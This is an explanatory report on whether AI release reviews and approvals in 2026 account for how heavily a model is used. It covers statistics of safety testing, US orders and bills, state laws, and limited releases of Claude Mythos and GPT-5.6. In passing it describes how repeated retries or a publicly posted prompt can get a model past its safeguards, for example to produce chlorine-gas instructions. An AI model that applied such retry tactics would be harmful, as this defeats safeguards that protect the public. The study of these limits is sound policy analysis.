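# Do approvals of AI model releases account for how much the model will be used?

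## What a release review examines, and what deployment volume means

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a user's text into an answer. A developer trains the model, often for months, and then releases it, making it available to people outside the company. Before release, the developer usually runs its own tests, a government laboratory may run more, and in some countries an authority must receive a filing or give its consent. "Release review" is the general term for any such examination. "Approval" is narrower and means a decision without which the release may not lawfully go ahead, or in practice does not.

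A reviewer can examine the model itself and its behavior in laboratory tests. But most consequences of a release come from use, and if two models have the same test results, one may still end up with a thousand customers and the other with a billion. Deployment volume is the total use of a released model. How far a reviewer can take it into account depends partly on how the model is released.

### Apps, programming interfaces, cloud resale and open weights

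Most people know AI models through an app or website, where the user types into a box and the developer runs the model on its own servers. Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' products send text to the model and use its answers. Cloud companies host models in their own data centres and resell access to their customers, so they hold those customers' accounts and usage records. Finally, a developer can publish open weights, which are model files that anyone may download and run.

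The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, citing Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of API access and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of open weights. For deployment volume, the important difference is whether anyone can measure how much a model is used. A developer that serves a model over an API can track users and their activity, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out, whereas misuse of downloadable models is hard to trace. The developer of a downloadable model also cannot withdraw copies that people already have.

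*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access. A release decision settles which parts of a system are available. Access depends on computing resources, the technical skill a user needs and how useful the system is to that user, and these conditions shape how far use can spread. Few households, for example, own the hardware to run a large model, even if they can download it. A review that stops at the release decision leaves most of these conditions unexamined.

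### Voluntary testing, notification, registration and permit

Release reviews also differ in legal force. Under voluntary testing, a developer lets outsiders try the model but can still release it whatever they find. Under a notification duty, the developer must tell an authority certain facts, such as how much computing power it used for training, but need not wait for an answer. The EU's AI Act imposes this kind of duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Registration goes further by requiring a service to appear on an official list before it opens to the public, as China does for public chatbots. Under a permit system, an authority must weigh the evidence and approve the release, as a medicines regulator does for a new drug.

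A permit is always an approval. Registration is an approval if the authority can refuse to register a model. Voluntary testing can become an approval without any change in the law if a developer does not dare to release a model against a government's wishes.

Reviewers can ask what a model can do, under which conditions the developer offers it, and how much it will be used. The first question covers, for example, whether the model can find and exploit a security hole on its own. The second covers who may open an account, which requests the safeguards block, and whether the weights stay on the company's servers. Reviewers can answer any one of these three questions without the others. The US order of June 2026, for instance, selects models by their cyber capabilities.

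Conditions on a model's release differ from its deployment volume, although a restriction on who may use a model usually reduces its use. When Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28, 2026, it at first offered the model only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. This condition keeps the number of users small for a while but gives no figure for how much they will use the model, and a small group of security teams running automated scans can generate a great deal of traffic.

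### Organisations, users, requests, tokens and agents

Measuring use requires choosing a unit, and the coarsest is the organisation. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI had more than two million business customers, but one of those customers could be a dentist's practice or a bank with 100,000 staff.

The most familiar measure of deployment volume is the number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company in September, and a month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than one billion monthly users for the Gemini app. Someone who opens an app once a month always counts in a monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four. OpenAI's monthly total must therefore be at least 1.2 billion, and its lead over the Gemini app is at least the difference between the two figures. Both figures also count users of a service,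 while a release review concerns a model. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts have had only the small Flash-Lite model since October 9, 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, which came out four days later, is available to consumers only on paid plans. The number of people who interact directly with Argon, which EU discussions call its "reach", must therefore be far below a billion.

A request is one message to the model and the model's answer. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and developers bill by the token. Google's APIs process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. The last unit, agents running at once, has become necessary because people now use models differently.

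An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools, so one person can use a model far more through an agent than through a chatbot. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe makes one request and uses perhaps 1,000 tokens. If the same person tells a coding agent to find and repair a fault in a program, the software sends the model a new request at each step, such as after opening a file or running a test. A job of 200 steps therefore takes 200 requests. Each request normally includes the record of the earlier steps, so an average of 50,000 tokens per request is plausible, and the whole job then uses 10 million. If that person starts ten such agents on ten faults, the total is 2,000 requests and 100 million tokens from a single user.

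Those numbers are invented, but published figures also show tokens growing faster than users. In the third quarter of 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users grew by about 5%, while tokens through Google's APIs grew by 40%. Over twelve months, users rose by 54% and tokens more than fourfold. The comparison is rough because API traffic comes from other companies' software, so agents explain only some of the gap. Before it reached a billion users, OpenAI reported that more than 900 million people a week used ChatGPT and just over 2 million used Codex, its coding agent. Codex had about 0.2% as many users as ChatGPT, but its share of the computing work was probably a good deal larger. A limit on the number of users, written with chatbots in mind, would restrict very little of that work.

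### What a clean test can and cannot rule out

The case for counting requests is that a model used more is expected to fail more often. If the failure rate p is the share of requests in which the model does some specified unwanted thing, the expected number of failures in n requests is n × p. The chance that a test of n requests finds no failures is (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 test requests show no failure | Expected failures per day at 100 million requests |
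|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 100 |

If a model fails once per million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost always find no failures, while a service handling 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 failures daily. Neither size is unusual. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, states that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

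If each request independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of one in a million, that chance is 0.1% after 1,000 requests, 63% after a million and 95% after three million. A service with 100 million requests a day handles three million in about 43 minutes.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate p after N trials without a failure. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms, N × ln(1 − p) is about −3, and for small p the logarithm is almost exactly −p. So p is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This limit is called the rule of three, and the true rate may be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and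 colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. Drug regulators require it when a side effect never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The limits are loose when applied to AI. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%, and that 2,100 prompts with no harmful answers would lower this limit to 0.14%. These rates are per harmful prompt, so the possible number of harmful answers depends on how many harmful prompts the service receives. If a service received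 100 million requests a day and one in a thousand were harmful, the AdvBench result would be compatible with as many as 570 harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials with no harmful answers.

Testing is still useful in Kaur's analysis, which compares two hypotheses about a model, one with half the failure rate of the other. For harms that occur in about 1% of trials, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. But once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds twofold. At 100 million relevant requests a day, that rate still means about 1,400 failures. Skilled attacks can partly make up for a small number of prompts. If an attack works on 90% of tries against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, a single failed try carries as much evidence as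 about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. This evidence helps a reviewer decide whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into the danger.

The rule of three can't give a bound for a 0% result without the number of trials, N, which developers do not always report. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI companies had published. The reported numbers count different things: repeated runs of one task at OpenAI, tasks with thirty attempts each at Anthropic, and between five and thirty attempts per challenge for Gemini. The audit used the earliest suitable document for each developer, so it doesn't measure how common missing counts are.

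In real use, p varies between requests because some prompts are far more likely than others to bring out a bad answer. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. Failures can also be correlated. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats independence as a working approximation and cautions that error margins based on it may be too narrow. In Broadwater's experiments, models with similar scores after a few runs per prompt showed substantially different failure rates when the same prompts were run many times.

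The expected number of failures in n requests is still n × p when failures are correlated, provided p is the average failure probability over the requests that actually arrive. Correlation changes the timing. A hundred failures may be spread over a day, or they may come within an hour because somebody has posted a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

### Harms that grow with use and harms from a single event

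For some harms, the expected count is the right measure. Ten times as many requests about medicine doses produce ten times as many wrong answers, and if a developer halves the failure rate while use doubles, the number of wrong answers stays the same. Bias also accumulates, though less obviously. A model's slight preference for certain names does limited damage when one employer uses it to sort applications, but when thousands of employers use it, they all rank the same applicants lower. Harm from downstream load, the work that use of a model creates for people and systems outside the developer, grows differently again. Volunteers who maintain a piece of software may welcome five machine-written bug reports a week, but they cannot read five hundred, so important reports are delayed.

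Other harms can follow from a single successful misuse. Jones and colleagues, whose running example is instructions for making chlorine gas, note that even one failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. For these harms, what matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. That chance rises quickly with volume and then stays near 100%, so a moderate cap on volume does almost nothing to prevent them. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. With 100 million attempts, at least one success is practically certain, and it remains so under a cap that allows a tenth as many. The chance falls to 63% at one million attempts and to about 10% at 100,000.

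The n in the formula counts only attempts by people who mean harm, so a billion requests for recipes add nothing to the risk of a chemical attack. It depends on who has access and how often each person can try again. Checking who the customers are may therefore cut dangerous attempts sharply while total use keeps growing. Retries matter because, as Jones and colleagues found, a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time can still produce usable instructions if somebody repeats it often enough, and an agent can do the repeating. Once open weights are published, nobody can check identities or limit retries on a stranger's computer, so the review has to rely almost entirely on examining the model's capabilities before release.

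The two sorts of harm also differ in how much time a developer has to respond. If a developer receives a hundred complaints about bad answers on the first day, it can repair the model or slow its spread, and a gradual release relies on this. There may be no such warning before a misuse that needs to succeed only once.

No single unit of volume suits every approval. For errors, it makes sense to count requests. For bias, it makes sense to count the people the model helps make decisions about, many of whom never use it. For load on others, the relevant measure is how much output reaches outsiders each week compared with how much they can handle, and the number of agents running at once is a fair proxy. For catastrophic misuse, a regulator learns more from the number of unvetted people with access, and how many retries each of them gets, than from total users or tokens.

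## The United States: pre-release review under the 2026 order, bills and state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI models, according to *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an overview by the law firm Slaughter and May. Instead, a June 2026 presidential order sets up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities, and a centre in the Commerce Department tests models under agreements with their developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and members of Congress have proposed several more. These measures mostly select models or companies by hacking ability, training compute or revenue. A November 2026 bill, under which developers would hand over their "deployment plans", has the wording most likely to bring in expected use.

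### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot place new duties on private companies without backing from a statute. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave three agencies 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary framework around it. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems.

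The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set a threshold on it, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they need not publish the threshold.

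Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model early. Developers and officials choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. General release comes after this limited release. The section ends with a clause that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

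Under the order, a participating developer hands over its model on terms that protect its secrets. It does not have to forecast the number of users, requests, tokens or agents, or report back when use grows. Whether a model is designated a covered frontier model depends only on its cyber capability. A specialised hacking model with 200 customers could therefore be covered, while a chatbot with a billion users and poor hacking skills would not be.

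This choice is defensible for the harm the order mainly addresses. Officials need to know if a model can break into a power company's network on its own, however many people will have access. The time limit also leaves room for large samples. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take three million clean trials, or about 70 prompts a minute for 30 days. Samples will be far smaller for hacking tasks that occupy an agent for hours. But even a perfect cyber benchmark doesn't estimate the harms that grow with use.

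A separate section of the order deals with one kind of downstream load, the software flaws that need repair. It directs the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, checks those found and sets priorities for repairing them. The same three agencies lead the review of models and help run the body that deals with the flaws those models find. They could compare the number of trusted partners, and the scanning each intends to do, with the number of flaws that software maintainers can repair in a month, but the order doesn't tell them to. Another provision encourages wider use by directing CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

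### The framework of August and the Commerce Department's agreements

The administration completed the framework on August 1 and previewed it to a selected group of technology companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, who have seen the rules, over everyone else. The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal-policy site Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed unknowns including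 which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Some details have leaked. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three sources connected to the order. By that account, the government reviews closed models whose capabilities could threaten national security and exempts open-source models. Reviewers work with the model in a secure environment, and the developer's employees face limits on using it during the 30-day review. This account is second-hand, and Conner still treated the framework's coverage as an open question two months after it was completed.

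If the exemption is real, it matters a good deal for volume of use. Officials who miss something before a closed model is released can still ask the developer for usage records or press it to slow down. With open weights they have only the examination before release, which the exemption would remove. A practical argument for the exemption is that anyone can publish open weights, including developers abroad who would never join a voluntary American programme, so a 30-day wait for American developers alone might achieve little.

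Developers often learn how people will use a model by letting their own staff work with it first. If the reported limit on employees' use keeps staff from doing much with the model during the review, officials will see it when the developer has the least evidence about how heavily people will use it.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the threshold of computing power or capability that triggers a review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades published unclassified limits, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A threshold in users or tokens would suit this approach even better, because it would reveal nothing about how a model attacks a network.

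Under an arrangement older than the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports. Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a later administration could easily close it.

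The order gives CAISI no role by name. The Commerce Department is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult, and the NSA has the power to designate models. An intelligence agency has good reason to care about hacking but less reason to ask how many teenagers will use a chatbot. CAISI, a civilian centre with a wider brief, would be a more natural place to ask how much a model will be used, but its agreements are voluntary, so developers can decline to answer.

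On September 29, technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary measure. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check the monitoring, outside auditors check the teams, and a board committee reads the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Monitoring during deployment continues as use grows, but its purpose under the accord is to detect dangerous behaviour in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A company could meet all four commitments without telling anyone outside how many requests it had served.

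### Whether this is licensing

In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Until then, developers had made that decision. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reposted by ChinaTechNews).

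Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, uses the same phrase and considers the framework voluntary in name only. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but the technology-friendly right has also criticized the arrangement. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system. The essay cited the administration's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model and the restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request.

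The best argument for the White House position is legal. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order. It would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly block an attempt without one. On this view, a developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, and the order's disclaimer only describes the limits of the president's power.

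De Mooy wrote in August that the process had run without published criteria or timelines, and that it had relied on government pressure and on developers' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. An export-control order, issued outside the voluntary framework, had also shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Competitors that saw this happen have reason to treat a government request as an instruction, despite the disclaimers in the June order.

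Both descriptions can be accurate, because the official's denial fits the order's legal form and Conner's phrase fits how the system worked over the summer. The evidence suggests that the review was an approval in practice for closed models with strong hacking abilities, but it does not cover ordinary models.

The dispute matters for volume because a formal licence can carry written conditions, including a maximum quantity, which the applicant can read and appeal. Informal consent has so far produced lists of organisations, with no published figure for how much each may use the model. If officials have also discussed quantities privately with developers, the public and competing developers cannot tell.

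### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary system with a mandatory one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on November 10, 2026, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk. Gottheimer had announced it in September. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department, and the NSA would carry out the reviews.

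Before first releasing a covered model, a developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying, but could deploy if the government missed its deadline.

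Unlike the June order, that would be an approval in law. It would also limit the delay to about two months, so an understaffed NSA could not hold up a release indefinitely. But a model could reach the public unexamined if the agency fell behind, which is more likely when several developers release models in the same month. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations could not take over the task because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

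The phrase "deployment plans" could cover how much a model will be used. A plan might give only a release date and a list of products, or it might also include the expected number of users, the computing capacity set aside for them, the limits on requests per account and the number of agents a customer may run at once. Much would depend on how the Commerce Department wrote the regulations, and a legislator who wanted reviews to cover volume would need to amend only this item. The NSA might still have no use for the figures, since its review would concern dangerous capabilities. For the figures to matter, the regulations would have to let the agency recommend something in response to them, such as a slower start.

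The bill would require another review when a developer deploys a model after substantial modifications, but growth in use does not modify a model. Suppose a developer planned for 10,000 business customers, received clearance and a year later put the same model into a free app with 300 million users. Because the developer had not retrained the model, the bill would not require a second review unless the regulations also treated a departure from the deployment plan as a trigger.

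### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, relies mainly on publication and audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. Section 111 applies to frontier developers, with heavier duties for those with revenue above $500 million, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. These large developers would have to write and publish a framework for catastrophic risks that covers their thresholds, assessment procedures, security for model weights and deployment decisions.

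Developers would also have to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. It would give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended use and any restrictions, along with risk assessments and steps to reduce the risks. It would not have to include the expected number of users. Because developers could publish the report on the day of release, the requirement would notify the public without giving anyone a chance to object beforehand.

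The draft would have directed the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use and adoption to federal surveys, FedScoop reports. Such surveys can measure how many firms use AI, but they would not normally measure how many requests a particular model received. Reviewers would also not have the results when deciding on a release.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23. It would require the largest developers to undergo assessments by independent verification organisations, which are licensed outside auditors. The House text of *The FRONTIER Act*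 defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of detected risks are adequate.

Repeated assessments could in principle detect growth in use that a review at release cannot. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft called for audits every six months. At the recent pace of growth in Google's API traffic, use would almost double between two audits. An auditor who examined the developer's risk monitoring would probably see usage records and notice the increase. It is less clear whether the auditor would have to act on it, because the audit would judge the developer against its own framework. The auditor could check a promise to reassess safeguards whenever use doubles, but if the framework contains no figure for use, growth would not breach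 it.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also steers assessments away from harms that accumulate over many uses. It begins with a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Auditors looking for such a risk will focus on weapons and cyberattacks. Ten million slightly wrong answers about medicine doses may injure more than 50 people in total, but few victims would trace their injuries to the model.

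Incident reports come closer to measuring the effects of usage volume. Under the June draft, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials could take a rising count as a sign that a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for how much it was used, but only after harm had occurred. The count would also be weak evidence for rare events, since a rise from two incidents one year to four the next could easily be chance.

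The June draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on the development of frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the override would not apply after deployment or affect state laws of general applicability. This leaves states considerable room to regulate how much a model is used, since use begins only after deployment. A state might lose control over what a developer tests and publishes before release but still be able to regulate how a product operates once residents are using it.

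Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the American AI Security Act is likely to survive in its present form. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The reported changes do not include figures for how much a model will be used.

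Senate negotiators have discussed a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and what counts as reasonable usually depends on how many people are exposed. A court could therefore expect more of a developer with a billion users than of one with a thousand, even if the statute set no usage threshold. Companies would learn what the duty required slowly, through lawsuits over harm that had already happened.

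### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of three state laws on frontier models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The Illinois legislature then passed SB 315, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the state's response to the California and New York laws.

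The drafters of the federal bill borrowed its filing duties from the state laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the obligations in the June draft "largely mirror" the state ones. In California, every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, listing the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. No California official has to approve the report, and the developer can release the model on the day it publishes the report.

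No item on California's list measures how much a model is used. The computing threshold does not either, since it counts the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power may fall below the threshold, however widely the model is used.

California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Internal use covers the developer's own staff and systems, including agents that write its code. Those agents may use a great many tokens, so the summaries could cover the volume of use inside the company. There is no equivalent schedule for public use, which usually involves far more people. A developer may notice during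 its yearly review that its customer base has grown, but it is free to conclude that the framework needs no change.

Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It adds a requirement that the harm arise from a single incident, which excludes harms that build up across many requests.

### Revenue as a stand-in for volume

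Revenue is the only threshold in these laws and bills that rises with use, because a company that sells more tokens and subscriptions earns more. A revenue test works roughly as a way to catch widely used models when a company sells only access to its own models at a steady price, but it fails in several other common cases.

A small model may cost customers a hundredth as much per token as the strongest one, so models with equal revenue can differ greatly in how much they are used. The prices below are illustrative, and the last column compares the resulting usage with the traffic through Google's APIs, about 46 trillion tokens a day.

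| Average price per million tokens | Tokens sold for $500 million | Days of Google API traffic |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50 trillion | about 1 |
| $1 | 500 trillion | about 11 |
| $0.10 | 5,000 trillion | about 109 |

Revenue is an even poorer measure of use when a product is free. A company with 2.1 million subscribers paying $20 a month passes $500 million in annual revenue. Another company could give a chatbot to 100 million people, fund itself with investors' money and stay below that threshold. Open weights are an extreme case, because a developer may earn nothing from millions of downloads.

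SB 53's revenue threshold can also err in the opposite direction, because it counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates from all sources. A company that earns billions from advertising is over the threshold before anyone has used its first frontier model. According to CNA, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower measure in its May 2026 letter to the administration, with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from AI products and services or $100 million in annual spending on computing power for training. AI revenue tracks use more closely than total revenue does, but it still misses the use of free products.

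The FRONTIER Act's text also defines a developer's AI spending as the amounts attributable to development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. This leaves out the cost of running models for customers, which would be a better guide to how much the models are used than revenue is. Serving free users takes computing power too, so that cost rises with use even when revenue does not. A measure based on it would need adjusting as computing becomes cheaper, and would still miss copies of open models running on other people's machines.

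California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose product takes off in February does not count as large until the following January. The test also has only one threshold, so once a company passes $500 million in revenue, use of its models can grow a hundredfold without adding to its duties.

The revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small firms the cost of compliance, and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the federal draft likewise places its heavier duties on large developers. Legislators who want to know how much people use a model would do better to ask developers for usage figures directly, at least those that run their models on their own servers and so already have the figures.

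## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6: releases limited to a list of organisations

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models can find and exploit security flaws in software better than almost any human expert. GPT-5.6 is a family of general-purpose models that OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026. For a time, only organisations on a list could use Mythos or GPT-5.6, and US officials influenced who was on it. According to press reports, officials also worried that extra Mythos customers would overload Anthropic's computers, which is a concern about total use.

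### Fifty organisations in April, and the objection to seventy more

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also received access, for a total of about 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input, the text the model reads, and $125 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. At those prices the credits would buy at most 4 trillion tokens, about two hours of the traffic through Google's APIs. The credits did not limit total use, because partners could pay for as much more as they wanted.

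Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. A Wall Street Journal report from late April, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that administration officials told Anthropic they opposed the expansion because of security concerns. One of these people said some White House officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many more organisations without hampering the government's own use of Mythos.

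There is little evidence that officials were worried about computing power. The Journal article relies on one anonymous person, who attributed the worry to "some" officials, and it quotes no official confirming it. The article also reports that White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, had speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for the small April release, but that is a guess about Anthropic's motives and doesn't show why the White House objected to the larger list. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* put the worry in its headline and attributed it to the whole administration, but its source was the same Journal article, so it adds no confirmation.

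The worry is plausible, though. Anthropic had recently signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing power, but the projects would take time to come online. Developers do ration access when capacity is short. When OpenAI announced an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 for July, it restricted that version to selected customers while it expanded capacity. But the Journal pointed out that AI companies can give priority to certain users, such as the government. Anthropic could have reserved capacity for federal agencies and still admitted the 70 organisations.

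If the account is right, officials considered a model's total use when they objected to a wider release. But they were worried about the government's share of a scarce resource, and neither the accumulation of errors nor the load on outsiders comes up in the report. To judge the shortage properly, they would also have needed an estimate of how much each new organisation would use the model, and nobody has published one.

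On June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced a bigger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks beforehand, but it did not explain how it and the White House had settled their disagreement.

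A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the general public. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. A company that could not serve 70 more organisations in April would probably not have released the same kind of model to everyone in June, so Anthropic may have gained capacity, or the shortage may never have been as severe as the officials feared. Capacity may still have been tight, because when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, subscribers on most paid plans could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. The allowance limits volume per account, and Anthropic set it without any reported request from the government.

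### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

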